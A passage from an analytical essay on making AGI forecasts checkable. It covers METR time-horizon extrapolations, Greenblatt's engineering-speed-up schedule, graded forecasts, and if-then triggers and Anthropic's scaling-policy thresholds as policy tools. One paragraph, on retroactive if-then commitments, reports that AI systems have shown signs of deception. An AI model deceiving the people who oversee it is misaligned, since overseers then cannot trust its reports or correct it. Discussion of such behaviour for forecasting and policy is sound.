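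To fill in the earlier months, he kept the order of events in *AI 2027* but compressed the timing. In the scenario, AI of roughly this ability appears in September 2027. He judged that by October 2025 the real world had only reached the scenario's June 2025. That left 27 months of the scenario to fit into the 17 months before Anthropic's date, so every stage had to take about 60% as long as in the scenario.

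| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | What AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3× | half of the company's engineering tasks that take 1.5 hours |
| March 2026 | 1.8× | most tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | almost 3× | most tasks that take two weeks |
| September 2026 | 5× | most tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | – | virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | – | virtually all AI research |
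| March 2027 | – | "powerful AI" |

These steps are Greenblatt's, not Anthropic's. He assumed progress would be fairly smooth, so Anthropic could miss several and reply that it had expected a sudden breakthrough. He wished Anthropic had published its own steps.

He thought the real world would move three to four times more slowly than the table, so December 2026 would look like the table's row for March. The main reason for his 6% was that the schedule required much faster progress than the existing trend. He also expected the last few skills to be hard to automate, because AI would have to beat the best engineers at the hardest tasks rather than decent engineers at typical ones. Even once engineering was fully automated, powerful AI might still be one to four years away. Faster engineers don't speed up research by the same amount, because experiments still need computing power. He guessed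 that making engineers ten times as productive might make AI progress only about 70% faster.

### How 2026 compares with the schedule

Greenblatt extended METR's trend in the length of tasks AI can complete to the end of 2026 and got 16 hours at 50% success and 3 hours at 80%. AI passed both early: Todd says it reached 3 hours at 80% in April, and Kinniment and colleagues reported up to 27 hours at 50% in November. The 27-hour figure comes from a newer, harder set of tasks. Greenblatt had the older set in mind, but METR considered any figure above 16 hours on that set unreliable. If the two sets are roughly comparable, AI was about five months ahead of a trend in which task length doubles every seven months.

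AI can beat METR's trend and still be behind the schedule, because the schedule is about engineering work inside an AI company, which is messier than the self-contained tasks METR uses. To adjust for this, Greenblatt multiplied METR's figure by 0.5. That turns 27 hours into 13.5, more than the working day needed in March but far less than the two weeks needed in June. On this measure, AI in November 2026 seems to be where the schedule put it in late March or early April.

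The multiplier was a guess about 2025 and may no longer hold. In November OpenAI published measurements of its own research in *Research acceleration* (2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. That suggests a 50% horizon of less than four hours, at most about a seventh of METR's figure, although OpenAI tested its own agents and used research tasks.

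Naam finds a much wider gap. He estimates from other benchmarks that METR's 80% horizon for September was 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, implying that figure was about 12 minutes. But METR's own November figure was 27 hours at *50%*, so an 80% horizon of about five hours is more plausible. The gap would then be about 25 times, still far above Greenblatt's factor of two.

The comparison is clearer for inference software, which runs a trained model for its users. Under the schedule, AI can usually write a production-ready version for an unfamiliar chip by June. According to Udinmwen, OpenAI's agents were still failing 75% of complex inference coding tasks in November. Those tasks may be harder than the one Greenblatt described, but that failure rate is hard to reconcile with the full automation of research engineering a month later.

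AI was ahead of schedule on large projects with very exact specifications. It was scheduled to rewrite the compiler for the Rust programming language in October or November. By March, Cotra could already cite agents that had written a C compiler and a browser, though imperfectly. The same work would have taken people weeks or months.

The speed-up of engineers is the hardest step to check. Greenblatt defined a threefold speed-up as one worth as much to the company as having every research engineer work three times as fast, meetings included. In August, Lifland and colleagues collected several estimates:

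| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's study of developers | 1.04× to 1.2× |
| Greenblatt, for all AI research labour | 1.7× |
| Kokotajlo, for coding | 2× |
| Anthropic's staff survey, April 2026 | 4× |

METR thinks its own result is too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The estimate from Anthropic's employees is probably too high. If the employees are right, the June step of almost 3× was reached two months early, but if METR's study is right, progress toward it had barely begun. Greenblatt himself had expected 1.75× by December.

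Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reports the company's statement that agents now do three days' work for each day its researchers do. This figure doesn't belong in the table because it measures the amount of work done. Some of that work may be experiments that no one would have paid a person to run, so engineers aren't necessarily three times as productive.

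One estimate suggests that Anthropic was ahead of the schedule. Using METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Lifland and colleagues calculated in November that AI had made the company's progress 1.7 times as fast. Greenblatt thought a 70% gain might require engineers to be ten times as productive, which is twice the September step. Even Anthropic's staff had claimed only 4× in April. Greenblatt's conversion may be too pessimistic, AI may be helping with parts of research other than engineering, or the estimate may be too high. METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration of 1.3 to 3 times.

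The evidence suggests that everyday engineering is at least half a year behind the schedule, so Greenblatt's 6% still looks sensible. But he was too cautious about other things. He expected AI companies to have around $100 billion in annualised revenue by May 2027, and OpenAI and Anthropic alone passed that in July 2026. If powerful AI arrives in the autumn of 2027, he will have been right about Anthropic's window, but Anthropic will have been closer to the date than someone who put the odds above 50% only for arrival within ten years.

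### Extending a trend

Anyone can derive a checkpoint from a quantity that doubles at a steady rate. The formula is

date = today + doubling time × log2(target / current).

Going from 27 hours to a working month, about 167 hours, takes log2(167/27), or about 2.6, doublings. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, that would take about 9.5 months from November 2026. If progress falls back to the older rate of one doubling every seven months, it would take about 18 months.

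The next table adds a working year of 2,000 hours and an 80% success rate, starting from the rough estimate of five hours.

| Target | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One month, 50% success | September 2027 | June 2028 |
| One month, 80% success | May 2028 | November 2029 |
| One year, 50% success | October 2028 | July 2030 |
| One year, 80% success | June 2029 | December 2031 |

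If someone expects AGI by 2030 because they think AI will reliably handle year-long tasks by then, their forecast depends on the faster rate or something close to it. The two sides can use the end of 2027 as a checkpoint, when the 50% horizon would be about 350 hours at the faster rate and about 100 hours at the slower one.

The formula assumes that the starting figure is right. ErnestScribbler found that horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3, which would move each date by about four months at the faster rate and eight at the slower one. The formula also assumes that going from 27 hours to 167 is as hard as any other sixfold step. Fithian found that difficulty rises fairly steadily with length once tasks take more than half an hour, but no task in his data took longer than about 30 hours.

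The assumption that matters most is the constant doubling time. Suppose instead that each doubling takes r times as long as the one before. If the first takes D months, then n doublings take

D × (1 − r^n) / (1 − r).

The year-long target at 80% success needs about 8.6 doublings. With D = 3.6 months and a constant rate, AI reaches it in June 2029. If each doubling is 10% shorter than the last (r = 0.9), the date becomes September 2028, and if each is 10% longer, it becomes September 2030. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation puts superintelligence within a year. But compounding can't be extended very far. With r = 0.9, any number of doublings would take less than 3.6/0.1 = 36 months in total, so AI would complete tasks of *any* length, even a million years, before the end of 2029.

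AI Futures Project has partly moved away from time horizons, because its forecasters don't know what length of task would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any would. Their preferred quantity is the speed-up of coding, minus one. Kokotajlo puts the speed-up at 2×, expects an Automated Coder at 20×, and thinks the quantity doubles every five months. The same formula gives

5 × log2(19 / 1) = 21 months,

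or May 2028. The target is less arbitrary, but the starting figure is much harder to measure. If the true speed-up in August 2026 was 1.2×, as in METR's study, the answer becomes May 2029. If it was 4×, as Anthropic's staff reported, the answer is September 2027.

### How graded checkpoints have turned out

*AI 2027* is a scenario that its forecasters grade against events every few months. In August 2026 they concluded that real progress was at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace, depending on which measures they counted and how they combined them. At 75%, a year of real progress covers nine months of the scenario. They estimated that an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 if progress continued at that pace, or in early 2028 at 60%.

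The range hides large differences between predictions. Todd points out that the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. But the scenario also had the Chinese government bringing the country's AI projects together, which had not happened. The biggest error was about how much the public would care about AI. The survey the forecasters had chosen showed no progress, but AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year before, and they wondered whether they should have picked a better measure.

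A forecaster who misses a checkpoint based on a survey may be right that the survey was a poor measure. Epoch AI reviewed a set of forecasts for 2025 in which the median forecaster expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem. The result was about 0.6%, but people can worry about AI without ranking it above the cost of living. Still, a forecaster who is allowed to replace a measure after seeing the result can explain away any miss. It's safer to record the miss and start a new forecast with the better measure.

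The grade also depended on which predictions the forecasters left out. They dropped some older ones and didn't grade one about a Chinese company's computing budget for lack of data. Three months later, the November estimate for Anthropic put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the scenario.

Epoch AI's review covers 421 people who took a survey by AI Digest. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The benchmarks below test work related to AI research, and all but the first are scored as percentages.

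| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

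That is a good record for a year of fast change, but the same people did worse on questions that weren't about benchmarks. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be $16 billion, but it was $30.4 billion. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons to "high", which it did. A question about persuasion was cancelled because OpenAI dropped the category, which is a reason to include a clause saying when a question becomes void.

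Todd did much worse on FrontierMath than the crowd in Epoch AI's review, although he forecast several months later. He predicted a top score of 32% for the end of 2026, but it reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, he predicted 23% for the end of 2026, and AI reached 53% by the end of 2025. He did better on time horizons, where his forecast of 6 hours at 80% success for the end of 2026 looked about right in October. Of his five forecasts for the LEAP panel, three were within his stated range and two were far too slow.

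He gives two reasons. He couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old and new trends. He also hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%.

That second lesson suggests it is better to extrapolate the odds than the score itself, since a score of 60% can't double but its odds can. FrontierMath's rise from 2% to about 40% during 2025 multiplied the odds by about 33. Another nine months at that rate would have given about 90%, close to what happened. But OpenAI's o3 model had raised the score to 24% around the time the survey opened. With 24% as the starting point, the same calculation gives only about 54%. Anyone who sets a checkpoint this way has to state the starting score.

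Among the groups Todd compared, superforecasters were the slowest and AI experts did better. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. He suggests that what they promise within six months tends to arrive in six to 18 months.

Companies sometimes set checkpoints for themselves. In autumn 2025, OpenAI announced a goal of an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. On 6 September 2026, it announced in *Research acceleration* that it had met the first goal "according to our measurements". It defined an intern as a system that does clearly specified research jobs under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but it gave no required success rate. If one success on a long task was enough, OpenAI probably met the goal, but a 50% requirement would make that very doubtful, since its November result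 was 46% on tasks of only two to four hours. OpenAI deserves credit for naming a date in advance, but readers can't rely much on its own assessment. It could still make the March 2028 goal checkable by publishing the tasks and the required success rate now.

### Keeping the date whatever happens

Suppose Anna's checkpoint comes true in 2028. Cara, a third invented forecaster, had given it a 65% chance, like Anna, but she puts the chance of a pass before 2031 at 10%, like Ben. She expected AI to do well on freelance projects whether or not it was about to satisfy employers in three random occupations. She put the chance of success at the checkpoint at 90% if a pass was coming and 62% if it wasn't. The success raises her estimate of a pass from 10% to 14%, and a failure would have lowered it to 3%. She predicted the benchmark as well as Anna did and can reasonably keep her later date.

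This is the main objection to checkpoints, and real forecasters disagree in this way. Epoch AI's example is Lifland and Ege Erdil. Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, has argued that AGI is decades away, but he and Lifland disagree more about what benchmark scores show than about how fast they will rise. In Epoch AI's review, people who expected machines to surpass humans at every task by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. Overall, though, they were about as accurate as people who expected this later, so a year of results had given readers almost no reason to prefer either group.

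The same thing could happen with time horizons. Cotra suspects that most month-long software projects are collections of shorter tasks. If that were entirely true, AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could handle projects of any size, with some agents managing others. She thinks this probably won't fully work, but might work for a surprisingly large class of projects. Greenblatt thinks full automation of engineering might have to wait until AI can reliably do messy tasks that take years. When AI reaches a one-month horizon, Cotra may therefore think full automation is close, while Greenblatt may think AI is still at an early stage.

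Better measurement would help only a little. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps, as the Celsius scale does. Benchmarks measure something related to capability, but a steady rise in scores may reflect an uneven rise in ability, so two people can agree on every score and still disagree in good faith about how much progress is left.

The remedy is to write down the link between the checkpoint and the date while nobody knows the result. For Anna and Ben, this means adding the figures from the start of the section to their claim:

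> 10. The checkpoint is met if, by 31 December 2028, an AI system scores at least 50% on at least 200 freelance projects commissioned after its training ended. Anna gives this a 65% probability and Ben gives it 27%. If the checkpoint is met, Anna raises her probability of a pass before 2031 to 69% and Ben raises his to 33%. If it is not met, Anna lowers hers to 14% and Ben his to 1%.

Cara can sign the clause too, with her own numbers. Readers will then see that this checkpoint can't settle her disagreement with Anna, and can ask her for one that would. She might say she would raise her 10% to 40% if, by the end of 2028, employers in a randomly chosen occupation accepted AI's work as often as their own staff's. That checkpoint is worth using if, for example, Anna gives the event 50% and Cara gives it 15%.

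A forecaster who doesn't write down the link between a checkpoint and the forecast can change it later. In April 2026, AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo had cut the horizon he required of an Automated Coder from three years to one, a reduction of about 1.6 doublings. At the four-month doubling time he was then using, a plain extrapolation brings the date forward by about six months, with no change in what AI can do. He announced the change and gave his reason, so readers could separate its effect from that of the new data. A sceptic who quietly raised the requirement from one year to three after a good result would push the date back by the same amount, and few people would notice.

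Forecasters can depart from the link they wrote down. Greenblatt points out that failing the earlier steps needn't lead to a much later date if stronger evidence points the other way. Cotra's experience is a reason to be careful with that exception. In January 2026 she predicted a 50% time horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, but by March she thought this was far too low and guessed more than 100 hours. METR's November figure of 27 hours is much closer to her first prediction, although the tasks had changed. Forecasters who change their link should publish the new one beside the old, with the evidence that changed their mind, and let the judges score both.

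## Using the claim in law and planning

A government could use Anna's and Ben's forecasts to justify preparing now, to schedule a review, or to trigger an action such as a limit on training. The wording has to be stricter for uses where a mistake would do more harm.

| Use | What the wording has to settle | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing now | a rough event and a rough probability | money spent on staff and plans |
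| Scheduling a review | a date or a warning sign, and who calls the meeting | some wasted meetings |
| Setting off an action | everything in Anna's claim, including the judges and the appeal | a costly rule imposed wrongly or too late |

A claim needs more exact wording when it triggers a legal duty than when it informs a plan. A finance ministry deciding whether to hire AI testers doesn't need to know whether 58% counts as a pass when the human score is 60%. But if that score would force a company to stop training its best model, the company's lawyers would dispute how the claim defines a pass.

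### What a 10% chance can justify

Suppose a government can spend €1 billion now on testers, secure computers and emergency plans. If a system that passes Anna's test arrives before 2031, the disruption will cost the country €30 billion without this preparation and €10 billion with it. Preparation would avoid a loss of €20 billion, so it is worth the money if the chance of arrival is above

1 / 20 = 5%.

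The minister doesn't have to decide whether to believe Anna, who says 50%, or Ben, who says 10%, because both figures are above 5%. On Ben's figure, the choice looks like this:

| | A system arrives before 2031 | None arrives | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare now | €11 billion | €1 billion | 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 1 = €2 billion |
| Do nothing | €30 billion | €0 | 0.1 × 30 = €3 billion |

If Ben is right, there is a 90% chance that 2031 will begin with €1 billion spent and no such system. That outcome alone would not show that the decision was a mistake, because the government acted on a 10% chance and so expected it. A critic who calls the money wasted would have to show that the evidence at the time pointed to a chance below 5%, or that the government had misjudged the costs. For example, if preparation actually cost €3 billion, the break-even chance would have been 15%. Auditors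 can check what the preparation cost, and an emergency exercise can test the plans even if AGI never comes.

The same calculation rules out harsher measures. If a limit on training cost €15 billion in lost benefits and avoided the same €20 billion, it would be worthwhile only if the chance of arrival were at least 75%. Anna wouldn't support it even if AI met the 2028 checkpoint, because that would raise her probability only to 69%.

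The government could also wait for the checkpoint and prepare only if AI meets it. Ben gives that a 27% chance. He gives a 9% chance that AI meets the checkpoint and a system then passes before 2031, and a 1% chance that a system passes although AI missed the checkpoint. If a late start avoids only €10 billion of the damage, the expected cost of waiting is

0.27 × 1 + 0.09 × 20 + 0.01 × 30 = €2.37 billion.

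Waiting is better than doing nothing but worse than preparing now. It would be the best choice if a late start could still avoid more than about €14 billion, so the minister needs to know how long preparation takes as well as how likely AGI is.

Sarma and colleagues warn that people can use this kind of argument to defend almost any precaution. If someone claims that preparation would avoid a loss of €2 trillion, a 0.05% chance is enough to justify spending €1 billion. The costs of acting too early are easy to underestimate, because rules can favour large companies that can afford to comply, and nobody can count the research that never started. If these costs added €1.5 billion, the break-even chance would rise to 12.5%, and Ben's 10% would no longer justify the plan. But skilled testers would still be useful if AGI came in 2040. If half of the original €1 billion kept its value after a miss,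 the break-even chance would fall to about 2.6%.

### A date or a trigger

A law can take effect on a set date or when a trigger is met, meaning an observable condition that sets off an action agreed in advance. A date is simple, and no company can bring it forward or delay it, but it stays the same however fast or slowly AI progresses. A trigger depends on what AI can do, so people who disagree about when AGI will arrive can vote for the same law.

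*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), from the think tank Carnegie Endowment, explains how this could work for chemical and biological weapons. The trigger is an AI that can guide a malicious person through making and releasing such a weapon with a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10%. This person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The developer of such an AI may release it only if a determined user would reliably fail to get this help, and must store it where terrorists are very unlikely to be able to steal it. A developer that can't do both must not release or even keep the model. The sooner someone expects such an AI, the sooner they would expect developers to need strong safeguards. If they think it is decades away, they would expect little more than testing to be needed for now.

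Dates still matter because safeguards take time to build. Suppose a secure computing centre takes three years to build and must be ready when AI can do year-long software tasks with 80% success. Construction starts when AI can do month-long tasks with 50% success. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the centre will open about 15 months too late, but if they double every seven months, it will open six months early. A law could require a review when the trigger is met or on 1 January 2029, whichever comes first, so that it doesn't rely on the trigger alone.

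Sarma and colleagues give two examples of triggers: AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either should make planners revise any scenario in which AGI is a long way off. Because the triggers only prompt a review, their wording can be fairly loose, but a law that restricts companies would need tighter wording. If one success is enough, the C compiler that AI agents had written by March 2026 may already have met the first trigger. But if the trigger requires a 50% success rate, METR's November time horizon is still about one and a half doublings short of a two-week project.

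The trigger based on AI research needs an agreed measure. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of this research AI performs, and Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators monitor the figures. Claude led 26% of the research in August, according to Anthropic's earlier index. That figure may understate the share that counts towards the trigger, because AI could substantially automate a project that a person still leads.

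Sarma and colleagues advise against making any of these triggers automatic. AI has passed professional examinations and saturated benchmarks that were meant to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They think this is partly because people can't specify the right threshold in advance and dispute the importance of a threshold once AI crosses it.

The forum post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines a commitment, written in 2020, to pause AI development if AI showed signs of deception. It argues that developers should pause now because AI has since shown such signs. The argument's weakness is that its author chose the condition after seeing what AI did. But a trigger with no consequences is easy to ignore, so a reasonable compromise is to require the government, within 90 days of the trigger, either to act or to publish its reasons for not acting.

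### How triggers fail

A trigger can go off too late because measurements lag behind events. Anthropic told investors on 26 October 2026 that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its progress until afterwards. A week later, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), it added that this had already happened. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its early-warning threshold by 15 July, nearly four months before the company announced that it had. METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress was 1.97 times as fast as before, just short of the doubling that would cross the threshold. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not yet crossed it in July.

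One remedy is to add a buffer by setting the trigger to go off when tests suggest that the dangerous ability is near, but this makes false alarms more likely. Developers can't ask novices to build real weapons, so they rely on easier tests, such as questions about biology. An AI might pass these because it has memorised similar questions, or because they are much easier than helping with an attack.

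How many false alarms to accept depends on the costs. In the example above, the government would break even on the €1 billion preparation if it responded to 19 false alarms for every real one. For the limit on training, which costs €15 billion, it would break even at one false alarm for every three real ones. People also tend to stop respecting a trigger that has gone off without good reason. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects that if a model technically crossed a company's threshold but seemed harmless, the company would change the threshold or find a way to ignore it. He would like companies to honour the threshold anyway.

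The company that a trigger is meant to restrain often runs the tests that determine whether the trigger has been met. It could avoid setting off the trigger by giving its model poor instructions or too few tools. If the company wrote the trigger, it can also rewrite it. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its models' abilities far outstripped safety research, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. One executive's reason was that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

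Anthropic's argument is worth taking seriously, since a careful company that pauses alone may leave the lead to careless ones. The Carnegie Endowment suggests an escape clause that would release a company from its commitment if a developer that had made no such commitment was close to building a more capable model. A company using this clause would be limited to an excuse it had named beforehand, whereas it could rewrite its policy for any reason. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, so a law or contract that refers to the policy has to name the version.

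### When the expectation is the trigger

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in an amendment to its share prospectus that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models" (quoted in Zinner).

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets a threshold that can be met in two ways. The first is that the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is that Anthropic can "observe or expect" progress at twice the normal rate, with automated research plausibly a substantial cause and the trend seeming likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The normal rate means both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least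 three generations of models.

A good reason to let expectations count is that by the time test scores show that progress has doubled, the research behind it is already finished, and the next models may be well under way. Meeting the threshold also has fairly mild consequences. Anthropic plans ambitious security research, records of all critical AI development, tests of its models' behaviour and public risk reports. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the commitment as one to pursue the relevant goals in a published roadmap, and Anthropic calls those goals "not hard commitments". A false alarm would therefore only cause some safety work to happen earlier than necessary.

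The announcement would have been false if Anthropic didn't expect progress to double. Anthropic's internal forecasts could show that, but METR had to leave forecasts for future models out of its public report because Anthropic redacted them. Slower progress on the next models would show that the expectation was mistaken, but Anthropic did not specify which models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or by when, so it could always reply that the acceleration was still to come.

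Existing measurements couldn't contradict the announcement either, because Anthropic said it hadn't relied on them. Even 1.3 times the old pace, the bottom of METR's range, would have been compatible with an expected doubling. Cotra had concluded four days before the announcement that METR's findings already put Anthropic over the threshold. The announcement may well be correct, but its wording gives outsiders no way to test it. It also appeared in a document for investors, who may see rapid progress as a reason to buy as well as a risk.

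Anthropic could fix this by publishing a number and a date. Its policy gives the example of a normal year in which better methods and more computing power together have the same effect as a ninefold rise in computing power. At double that rate, one year would bring two years' progress, or an 81-fold rise. Anthropic could state an 80% chance of at least an 81-fold rise by November 2027, and say that it will withdraw the announcement if the rise is below 27-fold, which is one and a half years of normal progress.

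### "Already next year"

At the Annual EU Budget Conference on 20 May 2025, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we" thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050. "Now we expect this to happen already next year," she said, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *President of European Commission expects human-level AI by 2026*. She concluded that the next budget would have to respond fast.

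Critics wanted to know the basis for this statement. According to an open letter reproduced in *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), the Commission disclosed after a lengthy process that its President had relied on statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI, which the signatories called marketing. RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* reports that more than 70 scientists asked her to retract her statement and seek impartial evidence. The National (2025) attributes the letter to an Irish civil liberties group, which also accused her of helping to inflate a speculative bubble. *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025) reports that the letter had more than 200 signatures by 17 November and calls the episode "policymaking by speculation".

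The signatories were right to object to von der Leyen's sources. All three men run companies that benefit if governments believe them, and a public body should at least have compared their dates with independent forecasts. But the signatories also complained that the statements lacked "formal proof", which no forecast can have. It would have been more useful to ask what she meant by human reasoning and how likely she thought it was.

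Because nobody settled this, her statement still can't be marked right or wrong, even though 2026 is almost over. The word "approach" is vague enough that a defender could point to the open mathematics problems AI has solved this year, while a critic could reply that AI still fell short of Epoch AI's employee standard in November. The change from 2050 to 2026 is also hard to interpret, because the two dates may come from different people with different definitions.

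Von der Leyen could have argued for a flexible budget without saying that human-level AI was expected the following year. She also said that nobody could tell where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget period, which is already a good argument for flexibility. A 10% chance of human-level AI within that period might also have been enough. Her stronger claim made a sensible policy look as if it depended on a doubtful forecast.

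### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast of AGI, unlike a weather forecast, can affect how soon the event happens. Sarma and colleagues point out that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which may speed up development. Moore's Law, the prediction that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling, became a target for the whole industry. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep pace with it. Governments that expect AGI by 2030 might likewise race to build it first.

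Expectations can also slow AI development. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI carries no fixed probability of disaster, because the risk depends on what people do. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety and security measures could keep up. The pause could delay AGI under a definition that requires the system to be on sale. It doesn't void Anna's forecast, because she counts unreleased systems and her void clause applies only if three developers suspend training.

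If governments respond to a forecast, there may be no single correct probability to publish. Suppose AGI has a 60% chance of arriving before 2031 if governments leave it alone and a 20% chance if they slow it down. Suppose also that they will slow it down only if the official forecast is above 50%. If the forecaster publishes 60%, governments slow it down and the true chance becomes 20%. If the forecaster publishes 20%, they leave it alone and the true chance is 60%.

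A consistent number can exist if governments respond more gradually. For example, if the chance of a slowdown equals the published probability p, then

p = 0.6 × (1 − p) + 0.2 × p,

which gives about 43%. But the forecaster has to know how governments will react. It is easier to publish both conditional forecasts, 60% without a slowdown and 20% with one, since these stay correct whatever the governments decide. Sarma and colleagues want more forecasts of this kind, because a minister who hears that something has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know whether a given policy would change that.

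Conditional forecasts can also mislead, because governments are more likely to intervene when AI is advancing quickly. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely, and a pause would halve the chance of AGI in either case.

| | Chance of a pause | AGI before 2031, with a pause | AGI before 2031, without a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | 60% | 40% | 80% |
| Slow progress | 5% | 5% | 10% |
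| Overall | 32.5% | 37% | 31% |

Overall, AGI is more likely to arrive if there is a pause, because nearly all the pauses happen when progress is fast. But a pause halves the chances of AGI whether progress is fast or slow. A minister who saw only the bottom row might think that a pause would bring AGI closer. To avoid this, forecasters can give separate figures for fast and slow progress, or assume that the government chooses the policy at random.

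Nobody can score the forecast for a policy that the government didn't choose, either. A forecaster who opposes a pause could exaggerate its dangers without being found out, as long as there is no pause. This is less of a problem if the forecaster makes predictions about many policies before knowing which ones governments will adopt.

### Scenarios and probabilities

Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use forecasts to build scenarios instead of planning around one date. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, because it is plausible, would have serious consequences and would take preparation. Similarly, a government could plan for AGI in 2028, AGI in 2045 and no AGI at all, starting with measures that are useful in every case, such as hiring people who can test AI systems. It could wait for evidence of job losses before expanding retraining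 schemes, but passing the laws and setting up the offices for them takes years, so that work would need to start earlier.

This is good advice for designing a plan, especially because Sarma and colleagues consider predictions of a specific year much less reliable than trends in computing power and investment. But nobody can hold a planner to account for a set of scenarios without probabilities. Some event will resemble one of them, and the planner can then claim to have foreseen it, like the pundits Tetlock complained about. "Plausible" is also as vague as the "serious possibility" in Sherman Kent's estimate.

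A government can't avoid probabilities, because its budget implies them. If it spends €1 billion to avoid a possible loss of €20 billion, and has no other reason to spend the money, it is treating the chance of that loss as at least 5%. It may as well publish the figure it has in mind. A ministry could write "20% before 2031" next to its AGI scenario and still prepare for other scenarios. In 2031, an auditor could compare that figure with the ones its critics had given.
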